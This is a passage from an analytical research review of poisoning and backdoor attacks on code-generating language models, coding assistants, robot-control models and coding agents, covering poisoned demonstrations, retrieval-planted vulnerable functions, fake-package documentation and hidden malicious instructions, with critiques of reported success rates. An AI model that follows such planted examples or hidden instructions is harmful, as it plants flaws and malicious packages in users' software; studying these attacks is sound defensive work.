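This is much stronger evidence about code generation than the results for DICE, but it concerns an easier kind of attack. If the planted code is the same in every example, a model can copy it and still get the rest of the program right. A reversed condition or an off-by-one error has to fit into each new program, so it may not spread as reliably. The success rate in practice also depends on how often users write the trigger, since a strange phrase might work in every test but never appear in an ordinary request.

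### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Qu and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable to their attack. This could be true, because a model has to detect a pattern in the demonstrations to follow it. It would also fit the earlier results, in which buggy examples and swapped labels affected larger models more.

Three models are too few to establish that vulnerability is related to reasoning ability. Even if the two were unrelated, the rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The models also come from three companies and differ in their training data, safety training and much else. And GPT-4 may not have been the strongest of the three, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is newer and many developers considered it better at coding.

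Ge and colleagues make a similar claim from only two models. They say DICE works particularly well on stronger code models, and their evidence is that StarChat lost more accuracy than CodeLlama. But in defect detection, StarChat was less accurate than CodeLlama with five unaltered demonstrations, and it still lost more accuracy.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative because the models differ in fewer ways. Zhao and colleagues tested ICLAttack on three sizes of Falcon, an open model. On film reviews, the success rate fell from 96.2% with 7 billion parameters to 93.5% with 40 billion and 86.6% with 180 billion. The rate for OPT showed no steady trend with size, at 98.7% for the smallest version and 98.2% for the largest. Greater size therefore didn't make these models more vulnerable, although nearly all of the success rates were too high to rise much further.

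A stronger model may be better both at picking up a planted pattern and at recognising that the planted code doesn't belong. Which ability matters more probably depends on the attack. To find out, someone would have to give the same poisoned coding demonstrations to several sizes of one model.

### Programs that control robots

In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Liu, Zhou and colleagues poisoned demonstrations for models that write programs for robots. The model turns a user's instruction in ordinary language into a short program, which the robot runs. The demonstrations show the model which functions are available, such as those for walking to a room or switching on an appliance.

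The attack has two stages. First, the poisoned demonstrations teach the model to call a particular function when the instruction contains one of a few ordinary words. The function has an innocent name, but its hidden code then checks the robot's camera feed for a certain object. If the object is there, the robot does what the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The attacker must have installed this function in the robot beforehand, for example through an update.

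Liu, Zhou and colleagues used one language model to judge the poisoned demonstrations and others to improve their wording over 20 rounds. The changes affected only the English text and not the example programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote programs from prompts with eight demonstrations, half of them poisoned by default. The table gives the share of trials with both triggers in which the attack worked, and the share of instructions without the trigger word for which the model called the function anyway:

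| Test | Attack success | False activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household tasks in a simulator | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Handling objects in a simulator | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Four tasks involving images | 86.6% to 92.5% | 7.1% to 10.9% |

On one of the image tasks, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 90.5% of the time with the improved demonstrations, but only 20.6% of the time when the researchers poisoned eight randomly chosen examples without improving them. So the model did not simply copy whatever was in its prompt. Google's Gemini was more susceptible on the same task, at 94.3%, but it also called the harmful function in 19.0% of cases without the trigger word, which would make the attack easier to notice.

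The experiments also included vehicles. A small robot car failed in 57 of 60 runs when the trigger object was in view, and in 14 of 60 when it wasn't. In a closed test area, a full-sized autonomous vehicle hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the object present. In the other two, the camera didn't recognise the object. The vehicle hit no boxes in ten runs without the object.

In these tests, the installed function caused the physical damage, and the demonstrations only determined when the program called it. An attacker who can install a function in a robot could probably alter an existing one instead, such as its braking function, without poisoning any demonstrations. With poisoned demonstrations, however, the harmful function runs less often, so the owner is less likely to discover it.

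### Hidden instructions in customised coding models

An attacker can also give the model malicious instructions instead of demonstrations. Several companies let people build a customised assistant by writing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI's store has hosted more than three million of these assistants. Users generally can't read the instructions, so a malicious developer could hide one that tells the model to insert a flaw when a request meets some condition.

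Chen, Sun and colleagues tested such instruction backdoors on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3, in experiments that ended in March 2026. Their method, ARIA, uses a language model to write the malicious instructions and revises them for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it checks whether the backdoor works, whether the assistant still does its normal job, and whether an automated reviewer flags the instructions as suspicious. Each run cost $0.41 to $23.21 in fees.

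They compared ARIA with several older attacks, including a plainly stated rule and a version of BadChain adapted to coding tasks. These are the success rates, averaged over the four models:

| What the attacker wanted | Plain rule | BadChain | ARIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare vulnerable code safe | 97.2% | 55.5% | 92.7% |
| Put a phishing link in a code comment | 94.5% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
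| Write code open to cross-site scripting | 86.3% | 62.5% | 88.7% |
| Write code open to SQL injection | 46.9% | 36.2% | 57.5% |

Without malicious instructions, the trigger conditions produced the attacker's output in at most 7.5% of cases, so the backdoors caused nearly all of these results. For the last two rows, the researchers searched the generated code for a pattern that indicates the flaw, but didn't try to exploit it.

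Of these three attacks, only BadChain relies on worked examples, and its results suggest that poisoned demonstrations still affect recent models. It did worse than the plain rule on all four tasks. A model that has to infer a rule from examples may infer a different one, or none, which may explain this. But Xiang and colleagues designed BadChain for reasoning problems, and an attack designed for code might do better.

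The plain rule did about as well as ARIA on three of the tasks, so the main benefit of ARIA's revisions was that automated reviewers missed its instructions much more often. The backdoors also didn't always transfer between programming languages. ARIA got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to declare vulnerable code safe in 89% of cases in Python, but in only 5% to 21% in four other languages. The rates for GPT-5.4 were 100% in Python and 55% to 84% in the others.

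### Who could use these attacks

The attacks require quite different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What else the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICLAttack | Examples with correct labels | The trigger in the user's input, or control of the template |
| DICE | Examples with renamed variables | The user's code, and many trial runs on the same or a similar model |
| BadCodePrompt | Examples with planted code | The trigger in the user's request |
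| Contextual backdoor | Examples that call a harmful function | That function in the robot, and the trigger object in view |
| ARIA | Hidden instructions | Users who choose the attacker's assistant |

Several of these attackers would have little reason to use poisoned demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker may control the whole deployment, while users only send questions. Such an attacker could change the model's finished answers or replace the model. The developer of a customised assistant can write a rule in the hidden instructions, an approach that worked better than BadChain in tests by Chen, Sun and colleagues.

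The tool that Ge and colleagues describe is a similar case if the user installs it. A program running on a developer's computer may be able to read files, steal passwords or edit source code directly, so altering variable names in a prompt would be a roundabout way to do harm. The attack makes more sense if the supplier runs an online service that receives a request and returns only demonstrations. The supplier then sees the user's code, as DICE requires, but has no access to the user's computer or the model's output. It can influence the generated code only through the demonstrations it returns.

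Prompts that people sell or share are another realistic route for an attack. Qu and colleagues point to Fiverr, a freelance marketplace where people offer to write prompts. A company might buy a prompt for generating database code, or copy one from a public repository, and use it for months. The supplier has no further access after handing it over, but poisoned demonstrations keep working for as long as the prompt stays in use. They also look like ordinary examples. The buyer may well read the prompt before using it, and would notice an instruction to write insecure code much more easily than a small flaw in one of several programs.

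A supplier of this kind can't see the buyer's requests, so the main form of DICE wouldn't work. The transferable version could, but its effect on OpenAI's models was mostly small. A backdoor like BadCodePrompt's would work only if the trigger were something users already write. Liu, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since their triggers were common words. With the small robot car, two related words that weren't in the examples also triggered the attack, in 75% and 85% of trials. But a more common trigger makes the flaw appear more often, so someone is more likely to find it.

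The supplier could also leave out the trigger and put the same weakness in every demonstration, such as a query built by joining pieces of text. A model might then repeat the weakness in all its code. This would be easier to detect than a backdoor, but the supplier could plausibly call it an honest mistake.

Some systems save users' feedback on generated code and use it in later prompts, so an outsider may be able to supply demonstrations without persuading anyone to adopt a prompt or tool. *FDI* (2024) describes an attack on a reconstruction of one such system, Jigsaw, with GPT-3.5 as the model. The attacker, who needs only an ordinary user's access, first works out what restrictions the system places on feedback, then submits malicious examples that meet them.

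## Attack experiments that plant examples for retrieval

For an attack through the knowledge base to work, the retriever must select the planted example, and the example must then influence the code the model writes. In the experiments with vulnerable code, models usually reproduced the planted flaw once it was in the prompt, so success depended heavily on whether the attacker could predict what developers would ask for.

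For a prompt with one retrieved example, the two stages combine like this:

$$V = r\,v_1 + (1 - r)\,v_0$$

Here $V$ is the vulnerability rate, $r$ is the share of requests for which the retriever picks a planted example, $v_1$ is the vulnerability rate for those requests, and $v_0$ is the rate for the rest.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, consider an attacker who plants a backdoor in the retriever itself. The attackers in this section do not modify the retriever or the model.

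### Old vulnerabilities as planted examples

Lin and colleagues used 12,053 functions from ReposVul, a collection of security fixes in real software. Most are in C (6,956) or Java (2,810), and the rest are in Python and C++. ReposVul includes each function before and after the fix. The clean knowledge base contained only the fixed versions. They then planted vulnerable versions in it and asked four models to write each function from a description. Many functions had no usable description, so a language model wrote one from the fixed code. In a manual check, 86% of the sampled descriptions were judged accurate.

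They compared the keyword retriever BM25 with JINA, an embedding retriever. In the main tests, the prompt contained one retrieved example. When the attacker knew the request, the planted examples were the vulnerable functions most similar to it. These were the vulnerability rates with none, one and nine of them:

| Model | JINA: none | JINA: one | JINA: nine | BM25: none | BM25: one | BM25: nine |
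| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| *Requests that retrieved a planted example* | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% | 5% | 7% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single poisoned example "can compromise up to 48% of the generated code". But the judge flagged 29% of CodeLlama's programs even without a planted example, so planting one added 19 percentage points. The researchers chose a new planted example for each of the 12,053 requests, so the 48% is the rate across all those tests, not the share of a system's output that one file compromised.

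Planting one example produced most of the effect, and planting eight more added only three to six points with JINA. This makes sense when the prompt has room for just one example, because a second planted function can help only if the retriever did not select the first.

### How often the model reproduced the flaw

The formula gives a rough idea of what happened when a planted example did reach the prompt. For CodeLlama with JINA and one planted example:

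$$v_1 = \frac{V - (1 - r)\,v_0}{r} = \frac{0.48 - 0.62 \times 0.29}{0.38} \approx 0.79$$

The same calculation gives 60% for Llama 3, 68% for GPT-4o and 75% for DeepSeek-Coder. It assumes, perhaps wrongly, that requests that didn't retrieve a planted example kept the average baseline rate.

Another result from Lin and colleagues suggests that these estimates are too high. With five planted examples, the formula gives 83% for CodeLlama. But the paper also reports rates by type of flaw for only the requests that retrieved vulnerable code. For 25 common types, CodeLlama's rates range from 35% to 82%, with a simple average of 59%. Either CodeLlama reproduced the rarer types much more often, or its rate also rose when the retriever picked a secure example.

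The 38% retrieval rate is partly a result of how the researchers built the test. The knowledge base often contained both the planted function and its fixed version, which were almost identical. Without any planting, JINA ranked the right function first for 79% of requests. The planted example's rate is about half of that, which would be expected if the retriever scored the two versions almost equally. In a knowledge base without the fixed version, the retriever might return the planted one more often.

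### A rise that retrieval can't explain

The results for BM25 are inconsistent. With nine planted examples, the vulnerability rate rose by ten percentage points for CodeLlama and 11 for Llama 3, although only 7% of requests retrieved a planted example. Even if all of those requests had gone from a secure program to a vulnerable one, the rate would have risen by only seven points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since random variation across 12,053 requests should be about half a point. The other 93% of prompts should have contained the same secure example as before. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely token at each step, which makes the output nearly repeatable, so the rate for those prompts should have stayed almost the same.

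The language model that judged the programs may explain part of the higher rate for poisoned prompts. It was given a description of the flaw in the old version of each requested function and checked the new program for that flaw. If the prompt had contained a vulnerable example, the judge also checked for that example's flaw, so it had another chance to raise a false alarm. Lin and colleagues tested the judge on the vulnerable and fixed versions of every function, and their figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% to 19% of the fixed ones, depending on the programming language. The extra checks could therefore have raised the rate for poisoned prompts even where the generated code was no worse.

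This doesn't explain the small increases with BM25, though, because the extra checks should apply only when the retriever has picked a vulnerable example. It would explain them if the judge had received the flaws of all planted examples, retrieved or not, but the paper doesn't describe the procedure that way. The researchers may also have undercounted the planted examples that BM25 retrieved. In either case, the BM25 increases are weak evidence. The increases with JINA are much larger and more likely to be real.

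False alarms probably also account for much of the baseline. JINA usually gave the model a secure version of the function it had to write, but the judge still flagged 18% to 29% of the results. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found the judge correct on 72% of the C++ programs and 84% of the Python ones, a slightly wider range than the 77% to 81% given in the paper's text.

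### When the attacker doesn't know the request

In the second scenario, the attacker can see the knowledge base but not the requests. Lin and colleagues grouped similar functions and planted vulnerable counterparts of the most typical functions in each group. When they planted about 2,400 examples, equal to 20% of the clean knowledge base, JINA retrieved one for 9% of requests, and CodeLlama's vulnerability rate rose from 29% to 36%. When they planted a vulnerable counterpart for every function in the knowledge base, JINA retrieved one for 42% of requests, and the vulnerability rate reached 52%.

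The paper concludes that hiding the requests from attackers makes poisoning much harder. An attacker who knew the request reached a retrieval rate of 38% with one planted example, while an attacker who did not know it needed more than 9,600 examples to reach 35%. But the 38% rate comes from planting a different example for each request, so an attacker would also need thousands of examples to reach that rate across all requests.

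A fairer comparison is the number of requests affected per planted example. The attacker who knew the request affected 0.38 requests per example. The other attacker planted 2,400 examples and affected 9% of 12,053 requests, or about 0.45 per example. Planting without knowing the requests was therefore about as efficient, but that attacker couldn't choose the victim. An attacker has to know what developers will ask for to put a flaw in their particular project, but may not need to know if a flaw in any project will do.

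The test also favored this attacker, because every requested function was already in the knowledge base. Real developers often ask for code that has no close match there.

### What else affected the vulnerability rate

Lin and colleagues report that models produced 6.5% more vulnerabilities, in relative terms, with three retrieved examples than with one. With JINA and a known request, the average vulnerability rate of the four models rose from 46% to 49%. The share of retrieved examples that were vulnerable rose from 41% to 44%, so the average number of vulnerable examples per prompt roughly tripled, from 0.4 to 1.3. The three-point rise in the vulnerability rate is small by comparison. Secure examples in the same prompt may have offset the vulnerable ones, as one would expect if the model infers what kind of code to write from all its examples together.

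Models wrote more vulnerable code when the retrieved example closely matched the request. When the attacker knew the request, the vulnerability rate was 28% for the least similar examples and 53% for the most similar. But 42% of the most similar examples were planted, compared with 8% of the least similar, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. When the attacker didn't know the request, the vulnerability rate rose by 22 points as the share of vulnerable examples rose by 23 points. If the extra vulnerable examples were the only cause, nearly every one of them would have had to turn a secure program into a vulnerable one. Models probably also imitate an example more closely when it fits the request.

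The differences between programming languages are less convincing. The paper reports that models wrote vulnerable code most often in C++, but with JINA and a known request, the average rates for all four languages were between 45% and 47%. The gap was larger with BM25, at 42% for C++ and 30% to 36% for the other languages. C++ also had the fewest functions (510), and a manual check found that the judge was least accurate on C++ code.

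Rates also varied by type of flaw, from 36% for unrestricted file uploads to 79% for cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send unwanted requests to another site. The paper gives no rates by type for a clean knowledge base, so we can't tell how much of this is due to the planted code. Web applications often put their protection against request forgery in a separate component, so a single function may look vulnerable whatever example the model saw. The rate for request forgery was almost the same in both scenarios, while the rate for SQL injection was 62% when the attacker knew the request and 48% otherwise.

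### Flawed functions made for an expected task

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the attacker can use only existing vulnerabilities. An old flaw in code for unpacking archives may not help the attacker much if developers ask for a function that downloads a log file. CodePoisonRAG, the attack by Gadey and colleagues, starts from a secure function for a task that developers are likely to request. The attacker inserts a flaw of their choice and adds comments that falsely claim the code is safe.

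The researchers made 85 such functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, covering ten CWE classes. They added them to the same 12,053 fixed functions from ReposVul, so planted code made up 0.7% of the knowledge base. For each of the 85 expected requests, the retriever and re-ranker put the matching planted function among the three examples in the prompt. The attack then succeeded this often:

| Model | Outputs with the chosen flaw |
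| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion weights | 68 of 85 (80%) |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 of 85 (80%) |

These results are for a system without defences. The rates were lower, but still 40% to 71%, against a defence called CodeGuarder.

Both experiments retrieved examples with the same embedding model, so the gap between 100% retrieval here and 38% in Lin and colleagues' test probably has more to do with the prompt. A prompt with three examples can include both a flawed function and a secure one, so the planted function doesn't have to come first.

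A control test shows how much the planted code mattered. Gadey and colleagues gave CodeLlama the secure counterparts instead, and later the flawed functions without their false comments:

| Functions added to the knowledge base | CodeLlama's outputs with the chosen flaw |
| --- | --- |
| Secure counterparts | 25 of 85 (29%) |
| Flawed functions | 77 of 85 (91%) |
| Flawed functions with false comments | 79 of 85 (93%) |

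The flaw appeared in 54 more outputs than in the control, a difference of 64 percentage points. The false comments added only two successes, both for SQL injection, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The comments might still help the planted code get past a human reviewer, but the experiment didn't test that.

The effect also varied by flaw. CodeLlama never produced the chosen input validation flaw in the control test but produced it in all ten cases after planting. For unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, its count rose only from three to five out of ten. All three models produced this flaw in only five cases after planting, perhaps because safer ways of rebuilding objects are common in their training data.

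A language model, GLM-5.1, judged the outputs. It had to identify a complete path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation, and to answer "safe" if any link was missing. Gadey and colleagues report no human check of its verdicts. They also tried DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as a judge on Qwen's outputs, and it found the flaw in all 85, compared with 68 for GLM-5.1. The published results use GLM-5.1, which flagged fewer programs. Judging errors could change the success rates considerably, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 25 and 79, since the same judge assessed the control.

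The paper doesn't say who wrote the 85 requests. Each one describes the intended function of a planted example, so its wording may match the example better than a real developer's would. To test this, the researchers paraphrased all the requests. All 85 prompts still included a planted function, and CodeLlama produced the flaw 78 times. The attack therefore doesn't depend on exact wording, but the paraphrased requests still described the tasks the attacker had prepared for.

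The planted functions may also differ from the originals by more than a flaw and a comment. Qwen's outputs scored 0.59 against the planted functions on CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity, but only 0.17 against the secure originals. These scores should be much closer if the two versions were nearly the same. If someone wrote the requests to fit heavily rewritten functions, the planted versions would have had an advantage in retrieval.

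The attack was much less effective on requests the attacker hadn't expected. Of 50 tasks from a public security benchmark, eight retrieved a planted function, and six of those eight outputs contained the flaw. The overall success rate was 12%, and a few of the six might have been flawed without the attack, given the 29% flaw rate in the control test.

Gadey and colleagues also say their attack is stronger than Lin and colleagues', with an average success rate of 97% compared with 67% on four types of flaw with CodeLlama. The two experiments differ in their requests, judges and number of examples per prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that purpose-built functions work better than real vulnerabilities. None of the models was large by 2026 standards. The newest, Qwen 3.5, ran with its reasoning mode turned off, so the test doesn't show whether a model that reasons before it answers would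 notice the flaw.

### Documentation that recommends an attacker's package

Planted text can also lead a model to write code that is harmful only because of the packages it imports. Most programs rely on packages that developers install from public registries, where almost anyone can publish. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation that recommends an attacker's package in place of a popular one. The program can look fine and work as expected, because the malicious code would be in the package.

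Their method adds a short piece of apparent gibberish to ordinary documentation, which moves the document up the retriever's ranking. It also adds a comment that recommends the attacker's package, for instance by calling it safer. The comment makes this attack closer to prompt injection than the others in this section.

The prompt contained ten retrieved documents. An attempt counted as successful if the generated code imported the attacker's package. These are the results for three of the packages that the attackers imitated:

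| Model | matplotlib (Python) | pandas (Python) | scraper (Rust) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% | 16% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% | 20% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 23% | 96% |
| *Planted documents among the ten retrieved* | 7.4 | 6.9 | 9.4 |

The models received the same documents, so the differences within each column come from how the models responded to them. For matplotlib, about seven of the ten documents were planted, but GPT-4 Turbo imported the attacker's package for only 3% of requests, compared with 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Getting text into the prompt is therefore not enough for this kind of attack to succeed. Most models already have strong knowledge of matplotlib, which a planted recommendation has to overcome.

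The results for translated requests also show that an attack can succeed more often even when fewer planted documents are retrieved. When Ye and colleagues translated the matplotlib requests into French, the average number of planted documents in DeepSeek-V3's prompts fell from 7.4 to 4.9, but the attack's success rate rose from 27% to 42%.

According to the abstract, success rates exceed 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib and seaborn. For matplotlib, the rate passed 50% with only one of the six models in the table. For seaborn, the researchers tried five names for the fake package, and only one, which contained the word "malware", passed 50%, with two of the six models. The percentages suggest there were only 15 seaborn requests, so a rate of 53% means eight successes. Attacks on JavaScript packages succeeded at most 16% of the time with these models.

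Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the exact requests but has many similar ones. They split a set of real programming questions, using 80% to prepare the documents and 20% for testing. They say the attacker doesn't need to see inside the victim's retriever, but in the main tests the victim used the same retriever that the attackers had tuned their text on. The attack usually succeeded less often when the victim used a different one. For scikit-learn, another Python package, the success rate fell from 45% to 13% with one alternative retriever and to zero with two others, although about three of the ten retrieved documents were still planted.

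Planted documents made up between 0.02% and 2.81% of the collection, and according to the paper, the attack can work at 0.01%. But 0.01% of the collection was about 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib. By the same ratio, the 0.15% in the main matplotlib test would be roughly half of them. An attacker may find it easy to publish a few files but much harder to write half of the material on a popular package in a company's knowledge base.

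Some of the danger doesn't depend on technical skill. A much simpler version of the attack, with one plain recommendation and no text to improve the ranking, worked on GPT-4o-mini in 19% of the matplotlib requests. For scipy, it worked slightly more often than the full method (29% against 24%, a difference of one request).

A successful attack does no harm until a developer installs and runs the package, a step the experiment didn't test. Ye and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this type when they wrote the paper, though they got a commercial assistant to suggest a fake package by altering a reference file.

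### What each attacker has to know

All of these attackers can work without touching the model, but they need different information:

| Attack | What the attacker knows about requests | What else the attacker needs | Planted material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues, known request | The request itself | A similar function with a real vulnerability | One function per request |
| Lin and colleagues, unknown request | Nothing | A view of the knowledge base and many vulnerable functions | 20% to 100% of the size of the clean knowledge base |
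| Gadey and colleagues | The task, but not the wording | A secure function to alter | One function per task |
| Ye and colleagues | A sample of similar requests | A published package and a retriever like the victim's | 0.02% to 2.81% of the collection |

An attacker can often predict a task with little inside information, since many developers will ask for code that downloads a file or looks up a customer in a database. But examples planted for common tasks also face the most competition, because a large knowledge base may contain hundreds of good examples of each task. In the experiments based on ReposVul, the knowledge base had about 12,000 functions, and a planted function may have had only one or two close competitors. The 100% retrieval rate could therefore be much lower in a collection of millions of files.

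A planted example competes with fewer others when the task is unusual, but unusual tasks are harder for an attacker to predict. Developers who use a new or obscure library may be the most exposed, because the retriever can find only a few public files about it. An attacker who follows a project's public plans could publish an example before anyone else does. The model's training data would also contain less about such a library, so the model may be more likely to follow the planted example.

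## What has been observed in deployed coding assistants

In staged tests, researchers have got commercial coding assistants to write insecure code by changing or adding to the material the assistants read. The closest thing to a real incident is a 2024 case in which a ChatGPT user lost $2,500, but it isn't clear that anyone had planted an example for the model to copy.

### How an assistant gathers context

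When a developer starts writing a function or asks for one, a commercial coding assistant automatically collects code that seems relevant, puts it into a fixed template and sends the resulting prompt to a language model. The developer usually sees only the model's suggestion.

*XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven assistants, partly by intercepting traffic between them and their models. All seven automatically added code from the file being edited to the prompt, and all except Continue also added code from other files in the project. GitHub Copilot and Cody drew on other projects as well. None let developers view, limit or log what it had gathered. The prompts also didn't show who had written which code, so the model couldn't distinguish a stranger's code from the developer's own.

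Newer features collect more. Next edit suggestions, which appeared in 2025, predict the developer's next change and make it when the developer presses the Tab key. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, examined the source code of two tools with this feature, Copilot and the Zed editor. Besides the code around the cursor, the prompts can include:

- files the developer has recently viewed
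- recent edits, including ones the developer has undone
- functions from other files that the current code depends on
- an outline of the file, with any errors and warnings

A developer can influence a coding assistant's later suggestions just by opening a file. In one case that Lyu and colleagues cite, a user of the Cursor editor briefly opened a configuration file containing a secret key, and Cursor later suggested the key in plain text elsewhere in the project. This continued even after the user added the file to Cursor's ignore list. Cursor's developers confirmed that the list kept the file out of the project index but not out of the record of recently viewed code.

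### A renamed variable in a Copilot project

Štorek and colleagues tested one attack on Copilot in the VS Code editor. The test project was a website built with Django, a Python web framework. In their scenario, the attacker is a contributor who can change the project's code and expects a colleague to add a search feature soon.

Copilot first wrote the search feature using Django's protection against SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types SQL into a form and the database runs it. The researchers then removed one word from a variable name in the same file. This did not change how the program behaved, but Copilot now put the visitor's text directly into the SQL query.

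The result was the same in several sessions, and when the researchers moved the variable to another file and imported it. However, this is a single example that they found by experimenting beforehand, and they give no success rate for Copilot. Copilot's filter for vulnerable code did not block this suggestion.

Štorek and colleagues reported the problem to GitHub and write that GitHub has addressed it. They seem to base this on their later tests, in which the attack no longer worked. GitHub may have fixed the problem deliberately. But the attack depended on the exact name of one variable, so a routine change to the model or the prompt could also have stopped it, and other names might still work.

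The attack on Copilot renamed a variable without adding a flaw to copy or an instruction to follow. It is closest to Ge and colleagues' DICE, which also renamed variables in working code. The test shows that renaming variables can affect a product, but it isn't evidence that Copilot copies insecure examples.

### The same attack on models tested directly

The success rates in *XOXO* come from eight models that Štorek and colleagues tested directly, without a coding assistant. Each prompt contained three randomly chosen programming problems with their solutions, a new problem, and an instruction to follow the names and style of the examples. Štorek and colleagues then renamed variables and functions in the examples until the model failed a problem it had previously solved, or until they reached a limit on the number of tries.

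On two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the attack succeeded if the new solution failed at least one test. On CWEval, a set of security tasks, the code had to work properly but fail a security test. The table gives the success rates for three models, with the average number of tries in brackets:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 92% (145) | 98% (75) | 40% (4,690) |
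| GPT-4.1 | 82% (150) | 41% (233) | 50% (4,144) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion weights | 44% (501) | 73% (228) | 23% (5,927) |

(For GPT-4.1, the search favored names that made the model less confident in its output. The other two rows come from trying names at random.)

The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of 73% across all eight models. This combines 84% for ordinary bugs with 52% for vulnerabilities, and the vulnerability figure is based on very few tasks. The published scores are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, of which Claude solved 10 without an attack and GPT-4.1 solved 12. If these counts are right, the attack succeeded on only four tasks with Claude and six with GPT-4.1.

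If a random new name had only a 0.1% chance of producing a vulnerability, an attacker who tried 5,000 different names would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that worked. The results suggest that an attacker who can test names on the victim's request in advance can often find a harmful one, but they don't show that renaming a variable is usually dangerous.

Such an attacker has to predict the request and reproduce the rest of the prompt. Štorek and colleagues consider this realistic because companies tend to settle on a few assistants, which usually run their models with little randomness. They acknowledge that a name may work in one context but not in another.

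The attack also succeeded more often when the model's output was more random. On HumanEval+, the guided search succeeded against Qwen 51% of the time at the least random setting and almost 100% at a much more random one. But a model with random output will sometimes make mistakes even on the unaltered prompt, and the search succeeded if it found a single mistake. A fair control would run the unaltered prompt as many times as the search ran altered ones.

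In the three cases the paper describes in detail, the insecure code lacked an adequate check. GPT-4.1's code, for instance, no longer checked for line breaks in text that it put into an HTTP header. The renamed example in that prompt still contained its own security check, so the model hadn't copied the flaw from it.

### Insecure code elsewhere in a project

Lyu and colleagues provide more direct evidence of imitation in products. They took insecure Java code from popular GitHub projects and put it in one part of the assistant's context, while keeping the code around the cursor secure in most of the tests. They then triggered a suggestion by hand in Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed, with ten cases for each type of context. The table shows how many of the ten suggestions were insecure:

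| What the context contained | Cursor | Copilot | Trae | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secret key in a recently viewed file | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Insecure SQL in recent edits | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A password that the developer had typed and undone | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Unsafe deserialization in a nearby function | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test code that used file paths without checking them | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

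The results for keys and passwords are the clearest evidence of copying, because a model is very unlikely to guess a particular key. The SQL results are also fairly convincing, because three of the four tools usually followed the insecure edits even though the code being edited already used the safe method.

The perfect scores for deserialization and file paths are harder to interpret, since models often write insecure code without a bad example. When Lyu and colleagues asked the four tools for encryption or similar code and the context didn't suggest a method, the tools chose a weak one in 40% to 90% of cases. The published results don't include the deserialization and file path tasks with a clean context, so we can't tell how much the insecure examples in the context raised the scores.

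Zed repeated the insecure SQL in none of ten cases, but the open model it uses, Zeta, did so in 33 of 100 runs when Lyu and colleagues tested it outside the editor. If Zeta repeated it equally often inside Zed, the chance of seeing none in ten cases would be only about 2%. The editor probably made a difference, perhaps by leaving some of the edits out of the prompt. Success rates from models tested directly, including those in *XOXO*, may therefore poorly predict results for products that use the same models.

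These tests used insecure material that was already in the project, as it might be after careless work, and involved no outside attacker. An outsider whose code was accepted into the project could presumably cause the same effect.

### Documentation written for coding agents

A coding agent can edit files, run commands and look up documentation by itself. Many agents can load skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes an attack that hides harmful code in the examples in a skill's documentation. The attack relies on agents trusting those examples and following them when they write their own code.

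This is imitation, and the consequences can be worse than with a code suggestion because an agent may run the copied code before anyone reads it. The models tested are also much newer than those in most studies of poisoned demonstrations. Promptfoo, a security company, lists five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in its database entry *Agent Implicit Doc Execution*. The list doesn't show how often the attack worked on each model.

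Another experiment used Context Hub, a public collection of documentation for coding agents. Mickey Shmueli, the creator of a project called LAP, altered documentation to recommend a package that didn't exist, and ran three Claude models in isolated environments for a total of 240 runs. According to LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, Haiku added the fake package to the developer's project in every run and never gave a warning. In some runs, models also wrote the false advice into a settings file that later sessions read. Opus did this in 38% of its runs with one of the two services tested.

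Here the models relied on a false statement in the documentation, which is a little different from copying a flawed example. The same is true of Ye and colleagues' single demonstration on a commercial assistant, Copilot in VS Code. SC Media reports that Shmueli found no sign in Context Hub's public files of automatic scanning of submitted documents, though he couldn't rule out internal checks.

### Cases of hidden instructions

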